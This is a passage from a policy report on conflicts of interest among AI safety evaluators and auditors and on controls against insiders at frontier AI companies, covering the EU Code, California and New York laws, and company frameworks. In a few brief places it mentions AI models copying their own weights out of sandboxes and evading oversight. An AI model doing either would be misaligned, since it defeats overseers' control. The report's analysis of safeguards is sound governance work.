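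Recusal suits a committee on which only one or two members have a stake in the decision, because the others can still decide. The recused member doesn't have to give up their shares or project. But somebody has to recognise the conflict, and the remaining members may be reluctant to reject a friend's work. If every member of an AI company's safety committee holds shares in the company, recusal would leave nobody to decide.

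Divestment removes a financial stake completely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bars many of its employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in nuclear companies on a published list. US tax law lets federal officials who must sell an asset postpone the tax on the gain. Divestment is harder to apply to staff at a private AI company, who may be unable to sell their shares freely, and good candidates may refuse a post that requires them to give up a lot of money. It also does not remove conflicts that come from friendships or hopes of a later job.

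Structural separation gives the decision to people with a different employer, budget and career path, so it can address conflicts of interest that arise from loyalty and ambition as well as money. It is also the most expensive remedy. The outsiders need time to learn what insiders already know, and they can come to share the views of the industry they oversee.

### Precedents from nuclear power and biology

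#### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics argued that the commission could not judge reactors impartially while trying to get more of them built. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the other work to a research and development agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

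The split did not immediately change the regulators' thinking. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission reported that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had inherited much of its staff from its predecessor. The separation was also incomplete, because the Department of Energy still oversees safety at most of its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review the department's defence sites, but the board can only make recommendations.

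The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on nuclear companies, but those companies cannot select or dismiss its inspectors. The NRC also limits a resident inspector's time at one plant, normally to seven years, so that the inspector does not grow too close to its staff.

#### Biosafety committees

An NIH rule requires members of institutional biosafety committees to recuse themselves from decisions on their own projects, projects they expect to join, and projects in which they have a direct financial interest. They may still answer the committee's questions, so the committee can use their knowledge.

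The committee's outside members are a weaker protection because the institution chooses them, the other members can outvote them, and they may not know enough to challenge a specialist. The institution also benefits from the grants that approved projects bring in. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post committee meeting minutes online, which adds some disclosure.

#### Federal laboratories that hold select agents

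The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, jointly enforce the select-agent rules. CDC and the Agriculture Department also run registered laboratories, which creates a conflict of interest. To reduce it, APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories, and CDC leads inspections of the Agriculture Department's. APHIS therefore inspected CDC's laboratories after an accident in June 2014 in which CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax.

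Under this arrangement, a whole agency recuses itself. The weakness is that each agency knows the other will soon inspect it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. It also found that officials had generally dealt with conflicts only after others raised concerns.

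Britain separated inspection from funding after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England in 2007. The environment ministry had licensed and inspected the site and also funded much of its work. After an official review, inspection moved to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator.

### What AI developers and their evaluators stand to gain

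The sums at stake in AI are unusually large. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay going public until it could make confident safety decisions, which suggests that he saw a possible conflict between a listing and safety.

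Suppose a safety reviewer owns $2 million of shares, and a three-month delay would reduce the company's value by 5 per cent. Recommending the delay would cost the reviewer $100,000. A disaster would also lower the share price, so shares give staff some reason to be careful. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much a disaster harms everyone else.

Deadlines put pressure even on reviewers who have no financial stake in the company. A late objection disrupts a launch that hundreds of colleagues have prepared, so a reviewer may settle for a promise to fix the problem afterwards. Outside testers face the same pressure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test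 Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tests find more but can interfere with the release schedule.

External evaluators may depend on a developer for fees, future jobs or access to the next model. Access is the hardest to replace, because an evaluator can find other funders but only Anthropic can give it access to an unreleased Claude model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most agreements on non-public access are individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Senator Blumenthal has alleged that OpenAI gave its auditors one week of data, which, if true, is an example of a developer controlling scope.

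The European Union is considering draft rules that would let the European Commission obtain model weights and every level of access that a developer gives its own staff, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk. An evaluator with these powers would have much less reason to please the developer.

### The rules that evaluators follow

Evaluators' own rules concentrate on money, and much less on access.

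| Evaluator | Payment by developers | Rules on staff | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a US non-profit | Says it takes no payment for its evaluations, but has accepted free model access and computing credits | METR sets its own | Developers decide whether it gets access |
| AISI, part of the British government | None needed, since taxpayers fund it | Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and some need permission for later jobs | Developers give access by agreement |
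| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government | None needed, since taxpayers fund it | Federal law makes it a crime to work on matters affecting one's own finances, with an exemption for small holdings | Developers give access by agreement |
| Commercial auditors | Fees from the company they audit | The firm's own rules and any professional standards it follows | The client may not renew the contract |

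The American criminal law also covers officials negotiating a job with an organisation their work affects. It is therefore stricter than a declaration of interests, though it does not stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of a later job offer.

A developer that can block publication has power over an evaluator even if the evaluator refuses payment. METR, for example, disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text. Some review was reasonable because METR had received confidential information.

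The two government institutes have a conflict of interest similar to the old Atomic Energy Commission's. AISI is part of the ministry that promotes Britain's technology industry, and the American centre is part of the Commerce Department. The comparison is imperfect because neither institute licenses models. Still, a minister who wants an AI company to invest in the country might not welcome a harsh evaluation of the company's latest model.

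Evaluators have begun to write common standards. One, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the features being assessed. Brundage and colleagues report that it also requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the EU, is working on shared methods. Shared methods can limit bias indirectly by letting a second evaluator repeat a test and compare the results.

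Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They would also create a body to accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, but most of these proposals would restrict auditors too.

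Developers describe outside testing more cautiously. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), writes that third-party assessments can confirm claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts". The developers' internal teams carry out the main assessments, and under this approach the developer judges when an outside assessment is appropriate.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with at most about 2 per cent for any earlier model. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

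Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

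In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the announced one, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a somewhat different selection of problems. But because OpenAI, the funder, had seen the answers, outsiders found it harder to rule out cheating.

Earlier disclosure would have let the contributors decide whether to take part, but it would not have made the score easier to trust. The set of withheld solutions does more to make the score trustworthy, because it limits what the funder can do with its access. A safety evaluator could likewise keep some of its tests secret from the developer that pays for them.

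### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits.

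1. The company monitors its models during training and use, covering risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems are fixed.

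The accord has no rules on who appoints, pays or can dismiss these people. Under ordinary company practice, the answers would be as follows.

| Layer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls | Managers | The company | Managers |
| Internal checking team | Managers | The company | Managers |
| Outside auditor | Managers or the board | The company | Whoever hired it, or the company by not renewing the contract |
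| Board committee | The board | The company, often partly in shares | The board or the shareholders |

The developer provides all the money and holds nearly all the power to appoint and dismiss. The layers can still catch many honest mistakes, but they are weaker when the company as a whole would prefer not to find a problem.

#### The internal team

An internal team knows the systems well and can work all year, but its members' promotions and shares depend on the company. In a similar arrangement, the US government let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX airliner on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey of such employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The survey is good evidence that checkers feel pressure from their employer's interests, though it doesn't establish that this pressure caused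 the crashes.

AI companies could let the board committee appoint and dismiss the team's leader and set the leader's pay. They could also pay the team's members in cash instead of shares.

#### The outside auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. She also warns about firms that audit controls they helped to design. The gaps she describes are real, although her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in accreditation rules that it could meet.

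Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, is the best-known example of an auditor with too much income at stake. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then barred auditors of listed companies from selling their clients many other services, and required an audit committee of independent directors to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The accord already provides for both a board committee and an outside auditor, so the signatories could easily adopt this rule.

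They could also stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking or excusing a serious problem. A company that picks one at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting a lenient auditor. If it can sound out all five first, and their views are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8⁵).

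The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

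The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI company's safeguards. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit do not choose and pay them. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, but random assignment would be difficult at first because so few firms are qualified.

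The audit's scope is another weakness. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a weak control can meet that test. If a company decided to log only a tenth of its staff's queries, an auditor could confirm that it did so without asking whether a tenth was enough. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors choose their own criteria and compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice.

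They also warn that cheaper audits can detect errors but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. They describe four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and is the best current practice offers. An audit at the second level takes at least several months and includes interviews and a review of internal records. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels, which are meant to detect deception, are not yet feasible. An audit report that does not state its level of assurance could give readers too much confidence.

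#### The board committee

The committee has the best chance of overruling managers, but this depends heavily on how "independent" is defined. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director can own many of a company's shares and still count as independent. The rules were designed to protect shareholders from managers, but a shareholder may gain from a risky release.

A board's independence also depends on who chooses its directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so he can effectively replace its directors. Anthropic created a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trustees hold no shares in the company. This comes closer to separating oversight from financial interest, although the directors they choose may own shares.

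#### A voluntary promise

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes. Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". A company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but no legal duty under the accord. Binding duties come from separate state and European laws. The signatories acknowledged that Congress or regulators might later make the four layers compulsory.

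Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has since agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A short hiring deadline also favours firms the companies already know.

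*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration may let the AI industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. American nuclear operators created such a body in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other plants, and the operators' shared insurer uses its ratings when setting premiums. It worked partly because the operators feared that one more accident could ruin them all, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant that ignored the body's advice. AI companies may share that fear, but the accord provides no equivalent regulator.

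### Expert checkers with ties to the industry

Much of the expertise needed to check a frontier model comes from working on one. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AISI. Excluding such people would remove obvious ties, but the remaining evaluators might miss faults that an experienced developer would recognise. Somebody who left on bad terms may also be biased against a former employer.

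A long cooling-off period has a similar drawback, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within a year or two. A shorter ban on judging one's former employer would lose less of that knowledge. The biosafety rule is another compromise, in which people with ties explain the system and answer questions while others reach the conclusion. Desai's distinction between technical evaluators and assurance professionals fits this arrangement quite well. A team needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. The assurance professionals are more likely to have no ties to AI companies.

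Evaluators who work for several developers depend less on any one of them for income. A firm with five equally large clients would lose only 20 per cent of its income if one left. But Charnock and colleagues warn that such evaluators could inadvertently carry knowledge about one company's systems to another.

Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. An audit firm could also assign different teams to competing clients. These measures protect trade secrets reasonably well, but they can also block useful warnings. An evaluator who finds the same dangerous flaw at two companies should be able to alert a third. Confidentiality agreements could let evaluators report the flaw, without naming the companies or their methods, to a government institute that passes the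 warning on.

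## What AI laws and company policies require

AI companies have voluntarily adopted most of the controls described so far. As of December 2026, the two main laws in force with rules on insiders at frontier AI companies are the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). The White House accord is voluntary.

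The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection, but it gives little detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice drafted by independent experts, explains how to do this. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused.

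| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds as California |
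| Rule on insiders | Security must cover insiders, with a list of measures | The company publishes its own plan for protecting weights and follows it | Same as California |
| Internal use of models | Coverage is unclear | Summary of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 5 days | 15 days, but generally only if someone is hurt | 72 hours, with the same limit |
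| Highest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The European Code's rules on insiders

Each company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker its security should stop, including insiders. The Code's definition of insider threats covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, AI models that copy their own weights, and accidental leaks.

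Appendix 4.4 lists four measures against insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased model parameters" (the weights), or access to the systems that control who can reach them;
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats;
- sandboxes, which are sealed software environments that stop a model from copying itself out;
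- checks of training data for signs of tampering.

Other appendices of the Code add limits on access to unreleased weights. A company keeps a register of every device and place that stores the weights, and sets an alert for copying to a device it does not manage. It checks who has permission to access the weights at least every six months. It also limits how many people can access them without going through a hardened interface, and carries out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the Code does not define.

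The Code lets signatories replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so it sets a real but modest standard. It does not cap the number of people with access, impose a two-person rule or require repeat background checks. A single search of criminal records at hiring might be enough for the background check.

The background checks are also limited to people with access to the weights, so they leave out many who could misuse a helpful-only version by querying it. The rule would not have covered most of Anthropic's roughly 50,000 contractors with unfiltered access. The Code does require "appropriate security measures" when evaluation teams receive a helpful-only model, but it lets the company choose them.

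METR (2025) also points out that the security measures apply only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Exempting less capable models is sensible as a rule against theft, because a thief could download an equally good model for free.

The Code is harder to apply to a model that only a company's own staff use. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and an internal model may never be put on the market. But the Code counts a company's own use as "use" of a model, and a company's safety framework must take internal models into account. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the European rules arguably cover internal use, though less clearly than the American ones.

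A company's report to the AI Office must describe all its security measures and how far they match outside guidance, such as RAND's work on protecting model weights. Only national security law can justify redactions in that report. The public gets at most a summary, without details that could weaken security or reveal commercial secrets.

The Code also has a rule on conflicts of interest. A large company can show that it has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

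### Following a plan the company wrote

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

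The law sets no minimum standard for these controls. Suppose one company promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the model weights, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". If an employee at each company copies the weights alone, with permission, the first company has broken the law by breaking its promise, and the second probably has not. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks.

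Even so, a published plan has some value. A company must publish any material change to its plan, with the reasons, within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise. Outsiders can also compare companies' plans and ask about the gaps.

New York's version, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, copies most of this text but is slightly stricter. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The department could use this power to specify how much detail is enough.

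#### What the states learn about internal use

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

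Some kinds of insider harm fall outside the law's definitions:

- **Theft of weights.** A theft counts as a "critical safety incident" when it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sells the weights to a foreign government, the company may have nothing to report until somebody is hurt or a catastrophe follows. Under the European Code it would have five days.
- **Cyberattacks.** Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who used an internal model to help make a biological weapon could fit. An employee who directed the model through a cyberattack probably would not, because the law covers cyberattacks in which the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight".
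- **Contractors.** "Deploying" a model does not include giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. Opening a model to thousands of contractors who rate its answers may therefore not trigger the report that a company must publish with each new release.

Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms. A company in that position could need the exception, and would have to show both that it acted in good faith and that missing the platforms was reasonable.

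#### Small fines and a possible federal challenge

The American fines are small for large AI companies. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original penalties were ten times higher. In both California and New York, the fines apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and fail to report an incident without being fined under these provisions.

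The state laws may not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that California's and New York's could be prime targets. Public.Law's copy of the New York statute, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), still showed the January start date when the site verified it on 10 November.

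### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. The table compares Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and version 3 (September 2025) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Entries marked "Code" come from the European Code.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Code: background checks for people with access to unreleased weights | Screens employees and contractors and trains them regularly | Code: same as for Anthropic |
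| Access limits | Ties access to job roles; limits data leaving the network | Only authorised staff, with regular reviews and limits on the rate of access | Sets a RAND security level for each kind of dangerous ability |
| Multi-person approval | Two people for access to weights | Several people for access to weights | Depends on the RAND level; level 3 requires it for copying weights |
| Monitoring | Monitors access to weights and allows only approved programs on staff machines | Logs access to weights and looks for unusual staff activity | Code: software that detects intrusions on all networks and devices |
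| Outside audit | Independent security tests; outside review of some risk reports | Regular audits against general security standards, plus attack tests | Code: outside security reviews if internal expertise is inadequate |

The protection may differ more than the entries suggest. OpenAI states in its framework that it screens people, but it doesn't specify what the screening covers, whether it repeats the screening, or what would disqualify someone. Its outside audits follow general information security standards, which many software companies also meet. An auditor could find that a company meets these standards without asking how many people can use a helpful-only model.

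OpenAI's framework covers internal use only narrowly. Its risk assessments apply to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model could evade oversight, not that an employee could misuse it. California's law covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, so the state could object that the framework is incomplete.

#### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

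Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL, a scale loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aims to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and some insiders from stealing model weights, but not the most capable state hackers. About a week before applying the standard, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude employees who already had access to systems that process the weights, a group among the best placed to steal them.

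Anthropic's February 2026 risk report confirmed that sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service, "remain out of scope for ASL-3". Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data would still hinder any thief, but Anthropic does not claim that these defences would be enough to stop a sophisticated insider.

Later statements do not clearly change this. Anthropic advised the industry to protect itself even against chief executives, without claiming that it could do so itself. Later in 2026, the company disclosed lapses involving contractors and an unmonitored AI agent, which give little reason to think that it could by then stop a trained spy.

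The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the European Code, whose definition of insider threats includes senior staff and industrial spies. Anthropic could argue that its Security Goal covers insiders in general and that the Code lets companies add protection in stages as models improve. The AI Office would have to decide whether that is sufficient for models this capable.

Anthropic's admission is still more useful than a plain list of measures. OpenAI's framework does not specify how capable an insider its controls should stop. Google DeepMind's framework recommends only RAND level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for helping with weapons or hacking, and RAND did not design that level to stop insiders. Google, which has a long-established security department, may well do more in practice.

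### A proposal for confidential reports

Delaney and colleagues, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed a common format for internal-use reports in April 2026. It goes well beyond the legal minimum. The part on insiders would tell the regulator:

- roughly how many employees and contractors can query internal models, fine-tune them or reach the weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable;
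- how many can use versions with reduced safeguards;
- how the company checks people before hiring them for high-risk posts;
- every known violation of security rules, whether or not the person meant harm;
- how many people the company flagged for concern, and how it deals with them;
- security breaches and the company's response;
- the results of tests that imitate an insider, including one with a foreign intelligence service's help.

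A company would send a full update within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe. Otherwise it would report every three months. Each report would give the best arguments against its conclusions and explain anything it left out.

The counts are probably the most useful part, because a regulator can compare them over time. If 60 people could access the weights in one quarter and 240 in the next, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would rise from about 6 to 21 per cent. The regulator could then ask why the extra 180 people needed access.

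The number of people flagged is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety when the company also vets thoroughly and deters misuse. But a company that barely checks its staff will also flag few people. Similarly, a low rejection rate in the FBI's check of biologists could reflect good applicants or a weak check. The figure needs to come with test results showing how many imitation insiders the company caught.

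#### How much to keep secret

The proposal puts this information in a confidential annex so that insiders cannot use it to avoid detection. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests on their defences. Confidentiality may also make companies more honest, because if violations were public, a company that looked hard for them would seem worse than one that did not.

However, nobody outside the regulator could check a company's claims. California's office was not set up to supervise AI developers, and Delaney and colleagues accept that the usefulness of reports depends on the regulator's ability to assess them. Anthropic's mistaken rating in February 2026 shows the risk of relying on a company's own account. An outside reader might not have caught the omission, but a requirement to count everyone with unfiltered access could have led Anthropic to the contractor platforms.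 The annex would also be valuable to spies, so the regulator would need controls on its own staff.

Much of the information could be public without helping an attacker. A spy would gain very little from knowing that between 50 and 100 people can access the weights, unlike details such as which transfers trigger an alert, which would help him a lot. Companies could publish the counts in broad ranges, say whether they log all internal use, and state when an outsider last tested their defences. The regulator could confirm that these statements match the annex. US biosecurity officials already publish similar information each year, reporting how many people they refused access to select agents without naming anyone.

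### What a licensing regulator can do

Nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens need government permission to operate. In the United States, it is a crime for a laboratory to hold select agents without registering. Officials inspect the laboratory before they register it and regularly afterwards, and the government approves each person with access. A nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews the plant's security plan and sets requirements for background checks, psychological assessment and drug testing. NRC inspectors work at the plant full time.

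These regulators can also stop the work before anyone is harmed. In 2019 the CDC halted select-agent research at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems decontaminating waste water. Full operations resumed in 2020. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

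No AI regulator has comparable powers over staff. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own plan, but SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a site, reject an employee or suspend a training run. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power to demand information, examine models and have a model recalled from the market, though a recall has little effect on a model that only staff use.

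New York's law has one provision that resembles a licence, though it is closer to registering a business than to licensing a reactor. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The state does not approve the company's staff or security.

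### Whether AI companies should need a licence

The case for licensing is strongest where the harm cannot be undone. An inspector could discover that 300 people are able to copy a model's weights before anyone steals them, while a fine after the theft would not bring them back. A licence would also set a minimum that every competitor must meet, so a careful company would not fall behind by delaying a project until its controls were ready. It could also give the government a reason to run checks that companies cannot, such as checking job applicants against intelligence files.

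Opponents reasonably reply that officials can list dangerous pathogens and count reactors, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. They also point out that the usual substitute, a threshold of computing power, goes out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's threshold within a few years.

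Regulators would also need many people who understand frontier models. The same experts supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the EU would lose many of the best candidates under its usual hiring rules. A licensing office without enough experts would either delay every application or approve whatever companies submitted. If each approval took 60 days and a company developed a significantly new internal model every four months, the company would spend half the year waiting.

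Licensing can also protect established companies, which can afford the compliance costs, from new competitors. It would not bind developers in other countries, and it can make a weak control look official. Regulators of biological research and the NRC have both struggled to show which staff controls work, so an AI regulator that copied their rules would also be unsure which ones work.

These objections are strongest against requiring a licence for every new model, and weaker against a narrow licence for storing the weights of the most dangerous models or running them without safeguards. A narrow licence could cover a few hundred posts at a handful of companies. The government could vet the people in those posts, carry out inspections and suspend access. Officials would not have to judge whether each model was safe to release. The main difficulty would be deciding which models the licence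 should cover, and companies would have an incentive to argue that it should not cover theirs.

#### Steps short of a licence

Some American proposals would add outside checks without licensing developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would make each large developer hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier could not have a financial stake in the developer, and its pay could not depend on the result. From 2029 the verifier would need state accreditation, and the state could temporarily bar its staff from taking jobs with developers. But the verifier would mostly check whether the developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could still do well. The bill tries to address this by having verifiers report where a framework needs more clarity and detail.

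California has gone further in legislating for AI audits but does not yet require developers to have them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes one act that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors based inside the companies and emergency shutdown powers. On-site auditors would be the closest AI equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors, provided they could see staff access records as well as test results. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

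## Effects on staff and research, and how staff raise concerns

Controls on staff can slow research, drive people out of a field and put innocent employees under suspicion. They can also make staff afraid to report problems, which makes the work less safe.

### What the select-agent rules cost researchers

The best measurement of these effects comes from a 2010 study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the US laws of 2001 and 2002, and compared the counts with research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

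| Agent | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | About 17 | About 3 |
| Ebola virus | About 14 | About 6 |

Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research. But the total number of papers, the number of researchers writing them and the amount of collaboration between institutions all rose in both fields. Authors also left and joined the two select-agent fields faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers.

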